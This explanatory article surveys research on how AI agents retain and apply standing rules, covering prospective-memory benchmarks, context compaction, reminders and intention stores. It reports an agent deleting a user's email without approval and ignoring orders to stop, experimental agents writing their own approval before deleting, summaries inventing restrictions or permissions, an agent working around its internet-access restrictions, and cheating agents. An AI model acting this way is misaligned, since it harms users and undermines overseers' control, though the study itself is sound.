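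The to-do list improved the agents' performance only by reducing false alarms, which fell by a third. They made 358 correct selections with or without it. Writing down what was pending and when it was due seems to have stopped agents from acting too soon. This is surprising because people usually use lists to avoid forgetting, though the menu already gave agents some help with remembering.

Automatic nudges every 30 minutes had nearly the opposite effect. Compared with plain agents, the eight models made 36 more correct selections and 290 more false alarms, which lowered the score. In the F1 formula, each additional selection adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator. It therefore raises F1 only if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. That threshold was about 30 percent for the plain agents, but only 11 percent of the 326 additional selections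 were right.

The nudged models made only 97 more queries than the plain agents but raised 290 more false alarms, so misreading the channels doesn't seem to be the main cause. One query could lead to several mistakes, but a simpler explanation is that some models took the nudge itself as a sign that something was due. GPT-4o reacted in much the same way to the more insistent system prompt in *TriggerBench*.

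F1 treats a missed task and a needless action as equally serious, but which is worse depends on the task. Eight false alarms for each extra success would be intolerable if the action were emailing a customer, but might be acceptable if it were asking a nurse to look at a patient.

### Which triggers the agents caught

The next table shows how often the models selected a task when it was due. As before, the figures for visible cues are calculated, except in the last row. The last two columns overlap with the first three.

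| Setup | Cue in the scene | Clock | Other hidden channels | Set on an earlier day | Rescheduled or given a new cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 79% | 46% | 3% | 45% | 38% |
| To-do list | 80% | 45% | 2% | 38% | 42% |
| Optional nudges | 84% | 55% | 10% | 50% | 44% |
| Automatic, every 60 minutes | 77% | 55% | 11% | 32% | 44% |
| Automatic, every 30 minutes | 77% | 60% | 16% | 36% | 47% |
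| Three helpers and a coordinator | 45% | 60% | 5% | 11% | 21% |

As intended, the half-hourly prompts to look around helped the models catch tasks with hidden triggers. They caught 27 more tasks that depended on the clock and 15 more that depended on other channels. They caught about six fewer tasks whose cues were already visible, so the prompts did not help with triggers the models were going to read anyway.

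The clock was much easier for agents to use than the other channels. A single look at it shows whether any timed task is due, and the agents' instructions included a worked example of checking the time. The other ten channels were relevant to only 15 tasks in the week, and an agent that checked all ten at every step would make 800 queries to find them. The agents had enough information to check selectively, as a person might by looking at the appointment portal only on days when she was waiting for a form.

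In the last setup, three helper models suggested queries and tasks, and a coordinating model made the final choice. These teams together made 1,661 queries, eight times as many as the agents with half-hourly nudges, yet they caught only 6 of the 120 tasks on hidden channels other than the clock. Liu and Gabriel calculated that selecting every task most of the helpers proposed would have caught 20 of the 120, or 16.7 percent, the best result in the study. The coordinators had therefore rejected at least 14 correct proposals. But some caution was reasonable, because following the majority would also have produced 655 false alarms.

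Tasks set on an earlier day were hard in every setup. The models caught 21 of 56 with the to-do list and 25 without it, although the list might be expected to help most with these tasks. The instructions may explain this, because they limited the list to five items and told the agent to keep the most urgent, in a week with about twelve tasks a day. On Tuesday, an agent could easily drop a task due on Thursday. A longer list, or one kept by a program instead of the model, could well do better.

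Changed tasks caused a different kind of error. In one run, a one-off task had been moved to 11:00, when a routine dose of medicine was also due. Qwen3-32B checked the clock and selected the medicine but left out the other task. GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake in a run without any help. It carried out the actions that the scene called for but omitted one it had been told about on an earlier day. In both cases the agent was acting on other intentions at that step, much as models in *TriggerBench* often answered a second request and left out the reminder.

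### What the 65.1 percent refers to

The abstract of Liu and Gabriel's paper attributes the best score, 65.1 percent, to an agent using GPT-5.4, but their tables show that this figure is the average over all eight models with optional nudges. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1 percent in that setup.

The difference matters because later work uses the lower figure as the score to beat. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, report that a structured store of intentions lets small models surpass the published result for large ones. With the store, the small model Gemma-E2B scored 66.2 percent, which is above the average for the eight models but well below the 78.9 percent that GPT-5.3-Codex reached as a plain agent. Their best result, 82.9 percent with DeepSeek-Chat, exceeds every score in the original study.

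Qwen3-8B also accounts for most of the average gain from optional nudges, which raised its score from 42.0 to 71.9 percent and put it ahead of Llama 3.3 70B. Without Qwen3-8B, the averages would be 62.6 percent for plain agents, 64.1 percent with optional nudges and 65.0 percent with the to-do list, so the list would come first. The list helped six of the eight models, and optional nudges helped five. Half-hourly automatic nudges lowered the scores of six.

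Chance could explain much of this. Each model went through the same generated week once per setup. With 81 tasks, a model that catches about half of them could easily catch four or five more or fewer on another run. GPT-5.4 scored 63.8 percent with automatic nudges every hour and 74.1 percent with nudges every half-hour, although the two schedules must often have nudged it at the same steps. If the steps were spread over the whole day, they were more than an hour apart on average, so either schedule would have produced a nudge at most of them.

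Repeating the test with the same week gives some idea of how stable the scores are. Plain Qwen3-8B scored 39.8 percent in Zhao and Wu's run, close to the original 42.0, which makes its 71.9 percent with optional nudges look even more surprising. But a single week can't show how much the results depend on its particular tasks. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (2026) uses a sounder design, averaging each system's results over 30 random seeds.

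Overall scores also depend on the models and settings. Bei and colleagues ran plain agents on five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, with extended reasoning switched off, and these agents averaged 47.9 percent.

A few lucky or unlucky runs can't explain the large rise in false alarms under automatic nudges or the very low success on hidden channels. The order of the three best setups is much less certain.

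### Triggers that a model has to look for

On both accounts of prospective memory, a cue can bring back an intention only if the person encounters the cue. Suppose an airline's system prompt says to offer a new booking when a flight is more than three hours late, and the delay appears only in the flight database. However much attention the rule gets, it won't be triggered unless something checks the database. Triggers of this kind require monitoring however memory works, so the failures on PM-Bench's hidden channels don't favour the preparatory account.

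The tasks with visible cues are more relevant to the dispute between the two accounts. Plain agents caught 79 percent of them without nudges, and automatic nudges didn't improve on this, as we would expect if reading the cue is usually enough. But these agents knew they were taking a memory test and saw their open tasks at every step, which prepared them for the cues.

OpenClaw, a deployed personal assistant, already gives its model an extra turn every 30 minutes by default to check whether anything needs attention. PM-Bench suggests that the instructions for such a turn matter as much as its timing. They should make clear that finding nothing to do is a normal outcome.

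An alternative is to have ordinary software check for changes. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks in simulated web applications, such as waiting for a share price to reach a certain level. In one version, the agent could choose how long to pause before looking again. In the other, it could name a condition and leave the waiting to a program, which compared the page's text with an earlier copy every second and called the model only when something had changed.

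GPT-5.4 completed 68 percent of the tasks when it did its own checking and 75 percent with the program. Much of this difference came from 20 tasks whose condition never came true. The agent correctly kept waiting in 14 of them when it did its own checking and in 19 with the program. In some of the failures, it recognised that nothing had happened but stopped anyway. When the researchers stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, the completion rates were 56 percent with the agent's own checking and 69 percent with the program. The median cost per task in these longer tests was $4.65 and $0.48, respectively.

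The program was less useful when the agent had to open messages or calendar entries to find the trigger. Of the 42 tasks that required it to act during the wait, GPT-5.4 completed 60 percent when it checked for itself and 50 percent with the program. That is a difference of only four tasks, but it makes sense because the program can only detect what is shown on the page it watches.

If a deployer controls the source of the trigger, its software can send the event directly to the model. The test environment in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) has a policy that decides which events go straight into the agent's context. By default, the agent receives alerts about high-priority events and has to look up the rest. An airline could send flight delays to its assistant in the same way. The assistant would then read about the late flight in its context, as it reads about the spaniel,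 and would only have to connect the delay with the rule.

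## Two failures reported in deployed assistants

Companies rarely publish the conversations in which their assistants failed, so most evidence about standing instructions comes from tests. Two reports from real use are detailed enough to examine. One is by a user whose agent deleted her email, and the other is by OpenAI about ChatGPT.

### An agent told to wait for approval

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that an agent running on the personal assistant OpenClaw had begun deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Fortune (2026) confirmed her role at Meta and reported that the post had close to 10 million views.

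Most of the sequence comes from Yue's posts and screenshots, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted and described. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she had used the same setup on a test inbox for weeks and had come to trust it with small tasks. Tom's Hardware reports that while the agent was archiving old email in some other accounts, she asked it to look at this inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Yue explained that this inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, the automatic summarising of earlier context, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

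The agent then began deleting emails. One screenshot shows a command labelled "Nuclear option", which would trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. Yue asked the agent what it was doing and twice ordered it to stop, in different words. It carried on until she ran to the computer and shut down its processes.

If Yue is right about the cause, this was a storage failure. The agent's behaviour fits her explanation, since it was still sorting the inbox and had a list of emails to keep, but no longer waited for approval. The summary would show whether her instruction was kept, but no published account seems to include it. If the instruction was there, the agent had the rule and failed to apply it. Questioning the agent afterwards can't show which happened, because a question that mentions the instruction puts it back in the context.

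Compaction also doesn't explain why the orders to stop had no effect, because Yue sent them after the deletions had begun. The software may have queued her messages until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have read them and kept deleting.

### What compaction does to a rule

An agent that reads hundreds of emails soon fills its context. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual remedy, compaction. The software pauses the agent, has a language model summarise the work so far, and replaces the original text with that summary before the agent continues. Compaction is now routine and often happens well before the context is full.

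In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had several models summarise conversations of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries averaged only 350 to 860 tokens, depending on the model and the material. Summaries of 10,000-token conversations were about the same length, so a longer conversation leaves less room in the summary for each rule.

After compaction, the model has stored keys only for the text in its new context. If the summary leaves out the rule, a trigger has nothing to match, even if the trigger repeats the rule word for word. Preparation can't help either, because the model no longer has a rule to keep active. By contrast, a person who hasn't thought about an errand all day usually still has it in long-term memory.

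An agent can recover a lost rule if someone repeats it or the agent rereads a file that contains it. It may also do the right thing without the rule, out of general caution.

Whether a model still follows a rule after compaction depends largely on where the rule was. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave three models the same workplace rules in different places and then compacted the conversation. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, and by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory. An airline's rule about animals would therefore normally survive compaction if it was in the system prompt, but Yue had given her rule in a chat message.

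### How often rules survive a summary

Wang and colleagues modelled an experiment on Yue's report. They gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails, asked it to suggest deletions and told it not to act until the user said so. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The software compacted the conversation once, at 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "Keep going", which did not authorise any deletions.

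The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. These included 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction and 28 of the 75 where it had lost it (calculated counts). This supports Yue's explanation, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers continued each of 20 summaries five times, so only five separate summaries had kept the instruction.

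When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Storage failure doesn't explain these deletions, because the agent had just been given the instruction again. In one session, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. It had evidently recalled the rule, so this was an action failure. In another, the agent itself wrote something like an approval and then deleted an email. The summaries may have contributed by misdescribing the task. One changed it from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

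Chen's experiments more cleanly isolate the effect of losing a rule. In one task, an agent must not send email outside the company, and a user later asks it to do so. When the rule was still in context, none of seven models broke such rules in 189 trials. After compaction, the models broke the rules in 30 percent of trials. Chen also edited the summaries given to one model, GLM-5.1. It broke the rule 60 percent of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

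Violations rose by 6 points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, and by 50 points for rules specific to a company. Chen also tested unusually short summaries. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that remained fell from 88 to 23 percent.

To see what happens with leading models, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents that had to rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet or deriving their version from the original. They also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given instructions before a compaction. Estimates of how many rules survive a single summary differ widely:

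| Study | Rules | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 15 test instructions inserted into long conversations | 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues | 126 instructions from real software projects | 28.6% at most |
| Salle and colleagues | Three rules against cheating | 69% |
| Salle and colleagues | 269 instructions from real coding sessions | 81% |

Wang and colleagues mostly tested small open models. They also built many of their test conversations by joining separate ones on similar topics, so an instruction from the beginning could easily seem to belong to a task that was already over. The figures from Salle and colleagues are probably a better guide to current coding agents. But when a model from a different company judged the same real sessions, the share that survived fell from 81 to 75.5 percent.

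The kind of instruction lost matters more than the average loss rate. In the real sessions, summaries omitted 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. Yue's instruction was of a kind that summaries often omit. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without rules about how to work or what to leave alone. In their own experiments, summaries omitted rules even though the model was explicitly asked to include lasting constraints.

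Losses also build up because each summary draws on the one before. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules against cheating, and the tenth omitted 1.93. About 36 percent of the rules were therefore left after ten summaries. Fewer than 3 percent would have been left if every summary had lost 31 percent of the remaining rules, as the first did, so a rule that gets into the first summary seems more likely to be kept in each later one. Models also differed greatly. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 of the three rules on average, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

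Some of these agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context, so a missing rule isn't always the reason for a violation.

### Rules that nobody set

A summary can also contain a rule that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (November 2026), Chu looked for such rules in simulated office and coding tasks. Each task had a ledger recording which actions the agent could take freely, which needed approval and which were forbidden. Partway through, the model wrote a summary for itself. The software then deleted the rest of the conversation, including the user's request, and the same model continued from the system prompt and the summary. A simple program flagged suspicious summaries, and two AI readers compared the flagged ones with the ledger.

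On one set of new tasks, both readers found that 1.2 percent of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4 percent of gpt-oss-20b's contained a restriction that nobody had set. They found a false permission in 0.1 and 1.3 percent, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because the readers didn't see summaries that the program had missed. Both models are small, but three much larger ones also added restrictions to 0.3 to 1.7 percent of their summaries.

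In one task, the agent was free to publish a report on an internal wiki, but its summary listed asking for approval as the next step. Chu restarted the agent from that point four times, and it asked for approval every time. When Chu replaced the sentence about approval with meaningless filler, it asked only once. The requests were false alarms caused by an approval requirement that existed only in the summary.

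The effect was much weaker on new tasks. In the main test, which Chu had planned in advance, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summaries and in 119 with the filler, a difference that could easily be chance. Unlike the earlier restrictions, most of these arose when the agent asked to act on the wrong target, the system refused, and the summary turned the refusal into a general requirement. With the requirement deleted, the agent still didn't know the right target. When Chu wrote the true permission into the summary, agents asked in only 43 runs.

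False permissions are more dangerous. Replacing them with filler cut unauthorised actions from 24 of 120 runs to 7 of 120, although Chu decided to combine the two sets of runs behind this figure only after seeing the results. In a later set, the number fell from 17 of 48 to 11 of 48. Many false permissions arose after someone granted an approval and then withdrew it. In 13 of 18 such cases, the summary didn't mention the withdrawal. This is also a storage failure, but here the agent has lost the cancellation of a permission.

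Chu found that many of the invented restrictions began before the summary. In 46 of 64 cases from the tasks used to develop the study, the agent had linked the action with a need for approval in its earlier reasoning, often as a guess. The system prompt included the sentence "Some actions need approval" without specifying which, so Chu compared it with a version stating that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request require it. The comparison used paired runs of the same task by the same model, one with each wording.

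| | Development tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task designs | 24 | 60 |
| Pairs in which both summaries were readable | 1,862 | 3,305 |
| Unfounded restriction only with the vague wording | 76 | 59 |
| Unfounded restriction only with the specific wording | 14 | 9 |
| Share of all readable summaries, vague wording | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| Share of all readable summaries, specific wording | 1.8% | 0.3% |

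The comparison depends on the pairs in which only one summary contained an unfounded restriction. The development tasks produced 90 such pairs, which should have split about evenly if the wording made no difference. They split 76 to 14, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance less than once in ten billion trials. The new tasks gave nearly as strong a result.

The specific wording didn't make agents noticeably less careful. On the new tasks, they asked for approvals that the ledger required in 2,199 of 3,840 runs, compared with 2,205 under the vague wording. They took unauthorised actions in 260 runs, compared with 244. That difference could be chance, but the study was not designed to rule out a small increase in harm. The specific sentence was true in every task, because the rules or the request named every approval that was needed. In a company with unwritten requirements,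 the same sentence could discourage agents from asking when they should.

The new wording applied throughout each run, so the comparison doesn't show whether it changed the agent's work, the writing of the summary or both. It does suggest that a standing instruction to be on guard can cause false alarms if it doesn't specify what to guard against.

Similar problems have appeared at OpenAI. Chu cites an OpenAI report that an agent in training obeyed made-up restrictions from an earlier summary. In another report, OpenAI flagged 2.15 percent of one model's summaries and 0.27 percent of another's for containing instructions to hide failures or invent missing data.

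### A safeguard that weakens in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes a failure that compaction can't explain. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT responds properly to a user's first mention of suicidal intent by referring the user to a hotline, but much later in a long exchange it may give a reply that the safeguards should have prevented.

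The referral works like a conditional rule, triggered when a user expresses suicidal intent. But OpenAI says that it trained ChatGPT to respond this way and that the logic is "built into model behavior". Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns text into a reply. The behaviour therefore doesn't depend on a line in the system prompt, and summarising the conversation can't delete it.

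OpenAI also wrote that parts of the safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. The weights stay the same during a conversation, so this presumably means that the training has less influence on replies in a long exchange. The model still has the safeguard, so this is either a trigger failure or an action failure. In a trigger failure, the model may not connect a late, indirect reference to suicide with what the user said an hour earlier. In an action failure, it may recognise the danger but continue in the manner of its previous replies. OpenAI's example doesn't show which happened. The statement is good evidence that OpenAI had seen such failures, but it gives no transcript, failure rate or length at which the problem begins.

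OpenAI has since made several changes. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the company was testing a system that could pass sensitive messages to a more careful model, deciding message by message. The next month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an updated model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. The Decoder also reports OpenAI's figure of over 95 percent reliability in longer, more challenging conversations. Without a figure for the same cases in short conversations, this doesn't show whether length still affects reliability.

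Later results suggest that missed triggers were part of the problem. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice warning signs that emerge gradually and use them to interpret later requests. In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90 percent.

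The same update introduced *safety summaries*, short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation into another. They address a storage problem, because a model can't connect a request with a warning sign from a conversation it doesn't have access to. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's tests, so they sometimes contain errors, which could carry over into later conversations.

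OpenAI reports a related weakness in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training them to remember kept their behaviour in line for longer. The report doesn't give figures or state whether the instructions had left the context. In one incident, OpenAI had told an agent to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The instructions of the public project it was working on said to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The agent spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its internet access and submitted its results on GitHub. It may have forgotten OpenAI's instruction, or it may have remembered both and followed the wrong one.

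## Software that repeats instructions or watches for their triggers

If an assistant misses a rule, its developer can change the software around the model instead of waiting for a better model. The software can repeat the rule during the session, or store it with its trigger and give it to the model when the trigger appears.

### Reminders during a session

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OPENDEV, a command-line coding agent. Suppose its system prompt tells it to run the tests after every edit. It does so at first, but after about 20 tool calls (requests to read a file, run a command and so on) it silently stops, even though the instruction is still in its context. Bui consistently saw failures of this kind in sessions of more than 15 tool calls.

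OPENDEV's software therefore checks for eight situations before each call to the model. For example, the agent may have declared the job finished with items left on its to-do list, read five files in a row, or given up after a command failed. When the software finds one of these situations, it adds a short message to the end of the conversation, such as a list of the unfinished items. Specific advice, such as to reread a file that has changed, worked much better than a general instruction to try again.

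The software sends at most two reminders about unfinished items and three about a failed command, then accepts the agent's decision. Before Bui added such limits, some reminders appeared at every step and the agent got stuck responding to them.

Bui reports that reminders fixed each kind of failure, but gives no figures. Bui attributes the failures to fading attention to the system prompt, but an agent that has skipped the tests once may also be imitating its own example. Studies that report figures have found smaller benefits. Mittal's closing reminder raised compliance by about 2 to 6 points, and an accurate list of current rules raised it by about 8 points in *StateWise*.

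Anthropic uses reminders in its own chat apps. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, included in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, lists six reminders that Claude may receive when a classifier flags a message or some other condition holds. Anthropic adds one of them to the end of the user's message to help Claude remember its instructions in long conversations. For developers who build on Claude, Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* suggests reminders after each batch of tool results, and a short refresher every several turns while a special mode is on.

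The way attention works gives two reasons to expect a late copy to help. In the simplified formula for attention, a second copy of the animal rule would raise the rule's total weight at turn 60 from 25 to 40 percent, wherever the copy stood. If the copy comes after the customer's message, its vectors can also reflect the spaniel, which the original rule's vectors can't do because the rule came before the spaniel was mentioned. The word "animal" in the copy can attend to "spaniel", which gives the model another chance to connect them.

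Developers disagree about whether to send reminders as user messages or system messages. Bui sends them as user messages, because models complied with those noticeably more often. Anthropic recommends system messages for rules that must hold even if the user wants something else, since Claude gives the operator priority over the user. A user could also type a fake reminder, and Anthropic warns Claude about this in the Opus 4.7 prompt. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message that comes right after a tool result, because Anthropic trained them to distrust instructions in that position.

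### What reminders cost

A reminder costs very little if the software adds it at the end of the conversation. Providers store their processing of the conversation so far and charge less to reuse it, as long as the earlier text hasn't changed. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists $10 per million tokens to process new text and store it for five minutes, and $0.20 per million to reuse it. If the airline wants to add a 50-token sentence at turn 60, editing the system prompt would cost 9 cents because the model has to process all 9,000 tokens again, while appending the sentence would cost about a quarter of a cent.

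Copies of a repeated instruction pile up if they stay in the conversation, and old ones may contain outdated rules. Anthropic's API has a test feature that shows the model a reminder for one turn only. Later requests still include the old reminder, so the cached processing remains valid, but the model no longer receives its text.

The bigger problem is that repeating an instruction may lead the assistant to apply it when it shouldn't. If the airline repeated the animal rule after every message, the assistant would probably apply it when the customer mentions her spaniel at turn 60. But that mention would still be in the conversation when she asks about her seat at turn 61, and the new reminder might prompt the assistant to give the 48-hour notice again. The assistant might also give the notice to someone who mentions that their sister has bought a cat, much as some agents in PM-Bench seemed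 to take every nudge as a sign that something was due. The reminder should therefore specify when not to give the notice, including when the assistant has already given it.

Newer models may need less repetition. An Anthropic engineer writes in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that earlier models sometimes needed repeated instructions. For Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic removed over 80 percent of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, the model also keeps to users' preferences through tasks that take days, while its predecessors may have needed reminders. Neither source includes measurements of how often a model applies a conditional rule late in a session. A model's score on a coding evaluation can stay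 the same even if it starts to miss rules that don't affect whether the code works.

### Rules stored with keywords

OPENDEV's software can count unfinished items without processing the meaning of English text, but software that reminds an assistant of the animal rule only when it matters has to detect that a customer has mentioned travelling with an animal.

The simplest kind of store avoids this problem by including every rule in every prompt. Hong and colleagues use a small classifier to pick out instructions that users mean to last, and put them first. A similarity search then chooses which earlier exchanges to include after them. Without the separate store for instructions, the system's score for following them fell from 8.18 to 1.95. The drop is so large because the search can leave out a rule that doesn't resemble the current question, so the result mainly shows how much harm a storage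 failure does. The models had at most seven billion parameters.

The personal assistant OpenClaw has a feature that shows the model an instruction only when certain words appear in a message. OpenClaw's *Standing intents* gives the example of a user who wants to be reminded, whenever someone mentions the launch checklist, to confirm who is responsible for undoing a software release. The assistant saves the instruction in a database with one or more sets of keywords. When a message contains every word in one of the sets, the software adds the instruction to the model's context, hidden from the user, before the model replies.

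The matching doesn't use a model, so a message with the right words brings back the instruction as reliably at turn 5,000 as at turn 5. By default, an instruction can fire three times, with at least 24 hours between firings, and expires after 90 days. A user has to cancel it explicitly, because the software never infers a cancellation from ordinary conversation.

If the airline used the keywords "travelling" and "animal", the message "I'm travelling with an animal" would bring back the rule, but "my spaniel is coming too" would not. The airline could add "dog", "cat", "spaniel" and many others as separate sets, and would still miss "Biscuit is flying with me". The extra keywords would also cause more false matches. If the customer mentions her sister's new cat at turn 10, the software adds the animal rule, and the model correctly doesn't apply it. But the match still counts as a firing, so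 the 24-hour pause stops the software from adding the rule again when the spaniel comes up at turn 60.

The airline could remove the pause so that every mention of the spaniel brings the rule back. These defaults suit a person's own reminders better than a company's rules. A limit of three firings is sensible for "remind me to check the release", but a company rule has to work for as long as the company keeps it. An instruction can also last too long. If the airline changes its notice period to 72 hours, the old instruction remains active until someone cancels it or it expires.

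### Asking a model whether the condition holds

Keyword matching misses the spaniel because it can't capture meaning. Two newer designs keep the store of instructions but use a language model to check whether a condition holds.

Zhao and Wu record each intention as a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). At each step, a model turns new commitments into records and decides whether the old ones have been rescheduled, changed or cancelled. Ordinary code then filters out records that can't be due, such as those for another day. The model checks the rest, consults a clock or an inbox if necessary, and selects the actions that are due. The code then marks those actions as done.

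On PM-Bench, this store raised DeepSeek-Chat's F1 from 67.7 to 82.9 percent and Gemma-E2B's from 4.2 to 66.2 percent. With all six general-purpose memory systems that Zhao and Wu tried, DeepSeek-Chat scored lower than with no memory system, because retrieving related notes doesn't determine which tasks are due.

Much of DeepSeek-Chat's improvement came on tasks the plain agent had trouble tracking. Without the store, it missed four of the seven tasks set on an earlier day and five of the nine that had changed. With the store, it missed none of the first group and two of the second. False alarms rose from five to seven, the week took 16.4 minutes to run instead of 1.3, and the main prompts used two and a half times as many tokens. Gemma-E2B still missed seven of the nine changed tasks, so a small model can follow a well-kept list more easily than it can keep one up to date.

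With this design, the model receives the animal rule along with the spaniel message and has to decide whether the rule's condition holds. Current models can do this easily. But if the code that removes records relies on exact event labels, it may drop the rule before the model sees it, because no label matches "spaniel". The code also marks the record as done once the assistant has given the notice. That is correct for a dose of medicine, but if the customer later adds a parrot to the booking, the assistant has no pending rule to apply. The airline would need to keep the rule permanently active and separately record which animals the assistant had dealt with.

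### PRO-MEMORY

Bei and colleagues' PRO-MEMORY system makes this separation more carefully. Each record has a goal, an optional condition, a label showing whether it applies once or repeatedly, and links to the messages it came from. The record doesn't specify an action, because the right action may depend on what has happened by the time it is due.

When a message arrives, the model picks out up to eight pending intentions that the new message may affect and rereads the earlier messages linked to them. For each intention, it decides whether to act, wait, look something up, or close the record because someone has fulfilled or withdrawn the intention. It must find support for the intention in earlier messages and support for acting now in the current one. A final step combines the resulting actions with those the agent proposed independently. A one-off intention closes only after the agent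 has carried out the action.

In one PM-Bench example, the agent has to call an insurance desk at a set time. The memory systems A-Mem and T-Mem retrieved the intention when related events came up and proposed the call too soon. After someone cancelled the call, A-Mem proposed it again. PRO-MEMORY waited, then dropped the intention when the cancellation arrived.

PRO-MEMORY raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on PM-Bench from 52 percent without a memory system to 76 percent. False alarms fell from 0.225 to 0.10 per step. The table converts the published rates into counts for the whole week, which had 81 tasks.

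| Memory system | Sonnet 4.5: F1 | Done on time | False alarms | Haiku 4.5: F1 | Done on time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 35 | 18 | 45.6% | 39 | 46 |
| Plain search | 66.2% | 49 | 17 | 47.9% | 46 | 60 |
| RWM | 72.7% | 52 | 7 | 64.8% | 46 | 13 |
| PRO-MEMORY | 76.0% | 57 | 8 | 73.2% | 52 | 6 |

In RWM, which belongs to the first family of remedies, a separate model watches the agent work and decides whether to give it a reminder. These reminders produced most of the improvement that PRO-MEMORY did on Sonnet 4.5, and slightly more than PRO-MEMORY on GLM-4.7. Good timing seems to matter more than whether the system gives a reminder or proposes an action.

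In the runs in the table, PRO-MEMORY also received the evaluator's feedback after each simulated day, unlike the other systems, and used it to choose checks for the following days. When Bei and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models, PRO-MEMORY's average lead over its strongest rival on PM-Bench was 3.9 points with this feedback and 1.9 points without it. An airline could supply such feedback only if someone reviewed its conversations.

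Bei and colleagues then switched off parts of the system. When they discarded pending intentions at each new event, F1 fell by 2.17 points on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.91 on Haiku 4.5. The Sonnet 4.5 drop is equivalent to missing two or three more tasks in a single week, which could be chance. When they replaced the linked messages with an equal amount of recent text, F1 on Haiku 4.5 fell by 8.45 points and false alarms more than doubled. When they left one-off intentions open after the agent had acted, false alarms rose on both models.

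PRO-MEMORY loses surprisingly little when its store of intentions is switched off. One reason is that the acting model still has the information in its own context and in PM-Bench's menu, which lists the open tasks at every step. But the agent without a memory system had the same menu and did far worse, so most of PRO-MEMORY's 24-point gain on Sonnet 4.5 probably came from its other parts, such as the review of proposed actions, the feedback, or the extra model calls. The result for linked messages is easier to interpret, because a model judges better whether something is due when it can reread exactly what the user asked for.

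PRO-MEMORY did less well at deciding when to offer help in a second benchmark, which has no list of tasks to choose from. Sonnet 4.5 had to watch a user write or code and offer help at useful moments. With PRO-MEMORY, the share of opportunities the model missed fell from 88 to 6 percent, but the judge, a small language model, rejected 39 percent of its offers. Overall accuracy rose only from 67 to 68 percent, because the model missed fewer opportunities but made more needless offers.

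PRO-MEMORY should handle the spaniel well if the model includes the animal rule among the intentions it examines. It could examine every rule in a store of four, but from two hundred it has to pick eight, and that choice depends on the same link between "spaniel" and "animal" that the assistant originally missed. A near-match such as "Could I bring a dog on this flight?" can also mislead it, because the question is about travelling with an animal but the customer may not own one. If the airline labels the rule as one-off, the assistant may ignore the parrot, and if it labels the rule as recurring, the assistant may repeat the notice whenever the spaniel comes up.

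### Checking the rules before the assistant acts

A separate program or model can also check the assistant's work against the rules. Anthropic's *Best practices* describes how a Claude Code user can supply a script, such as one that runs the tests, that must pass before the agent can end its turn. If the script blocks the agent eight times in a row, Claude Code lets the turn end anyway. This method is stricter than OPENDEV's two reminders, but it works only for conditions that a program can test.

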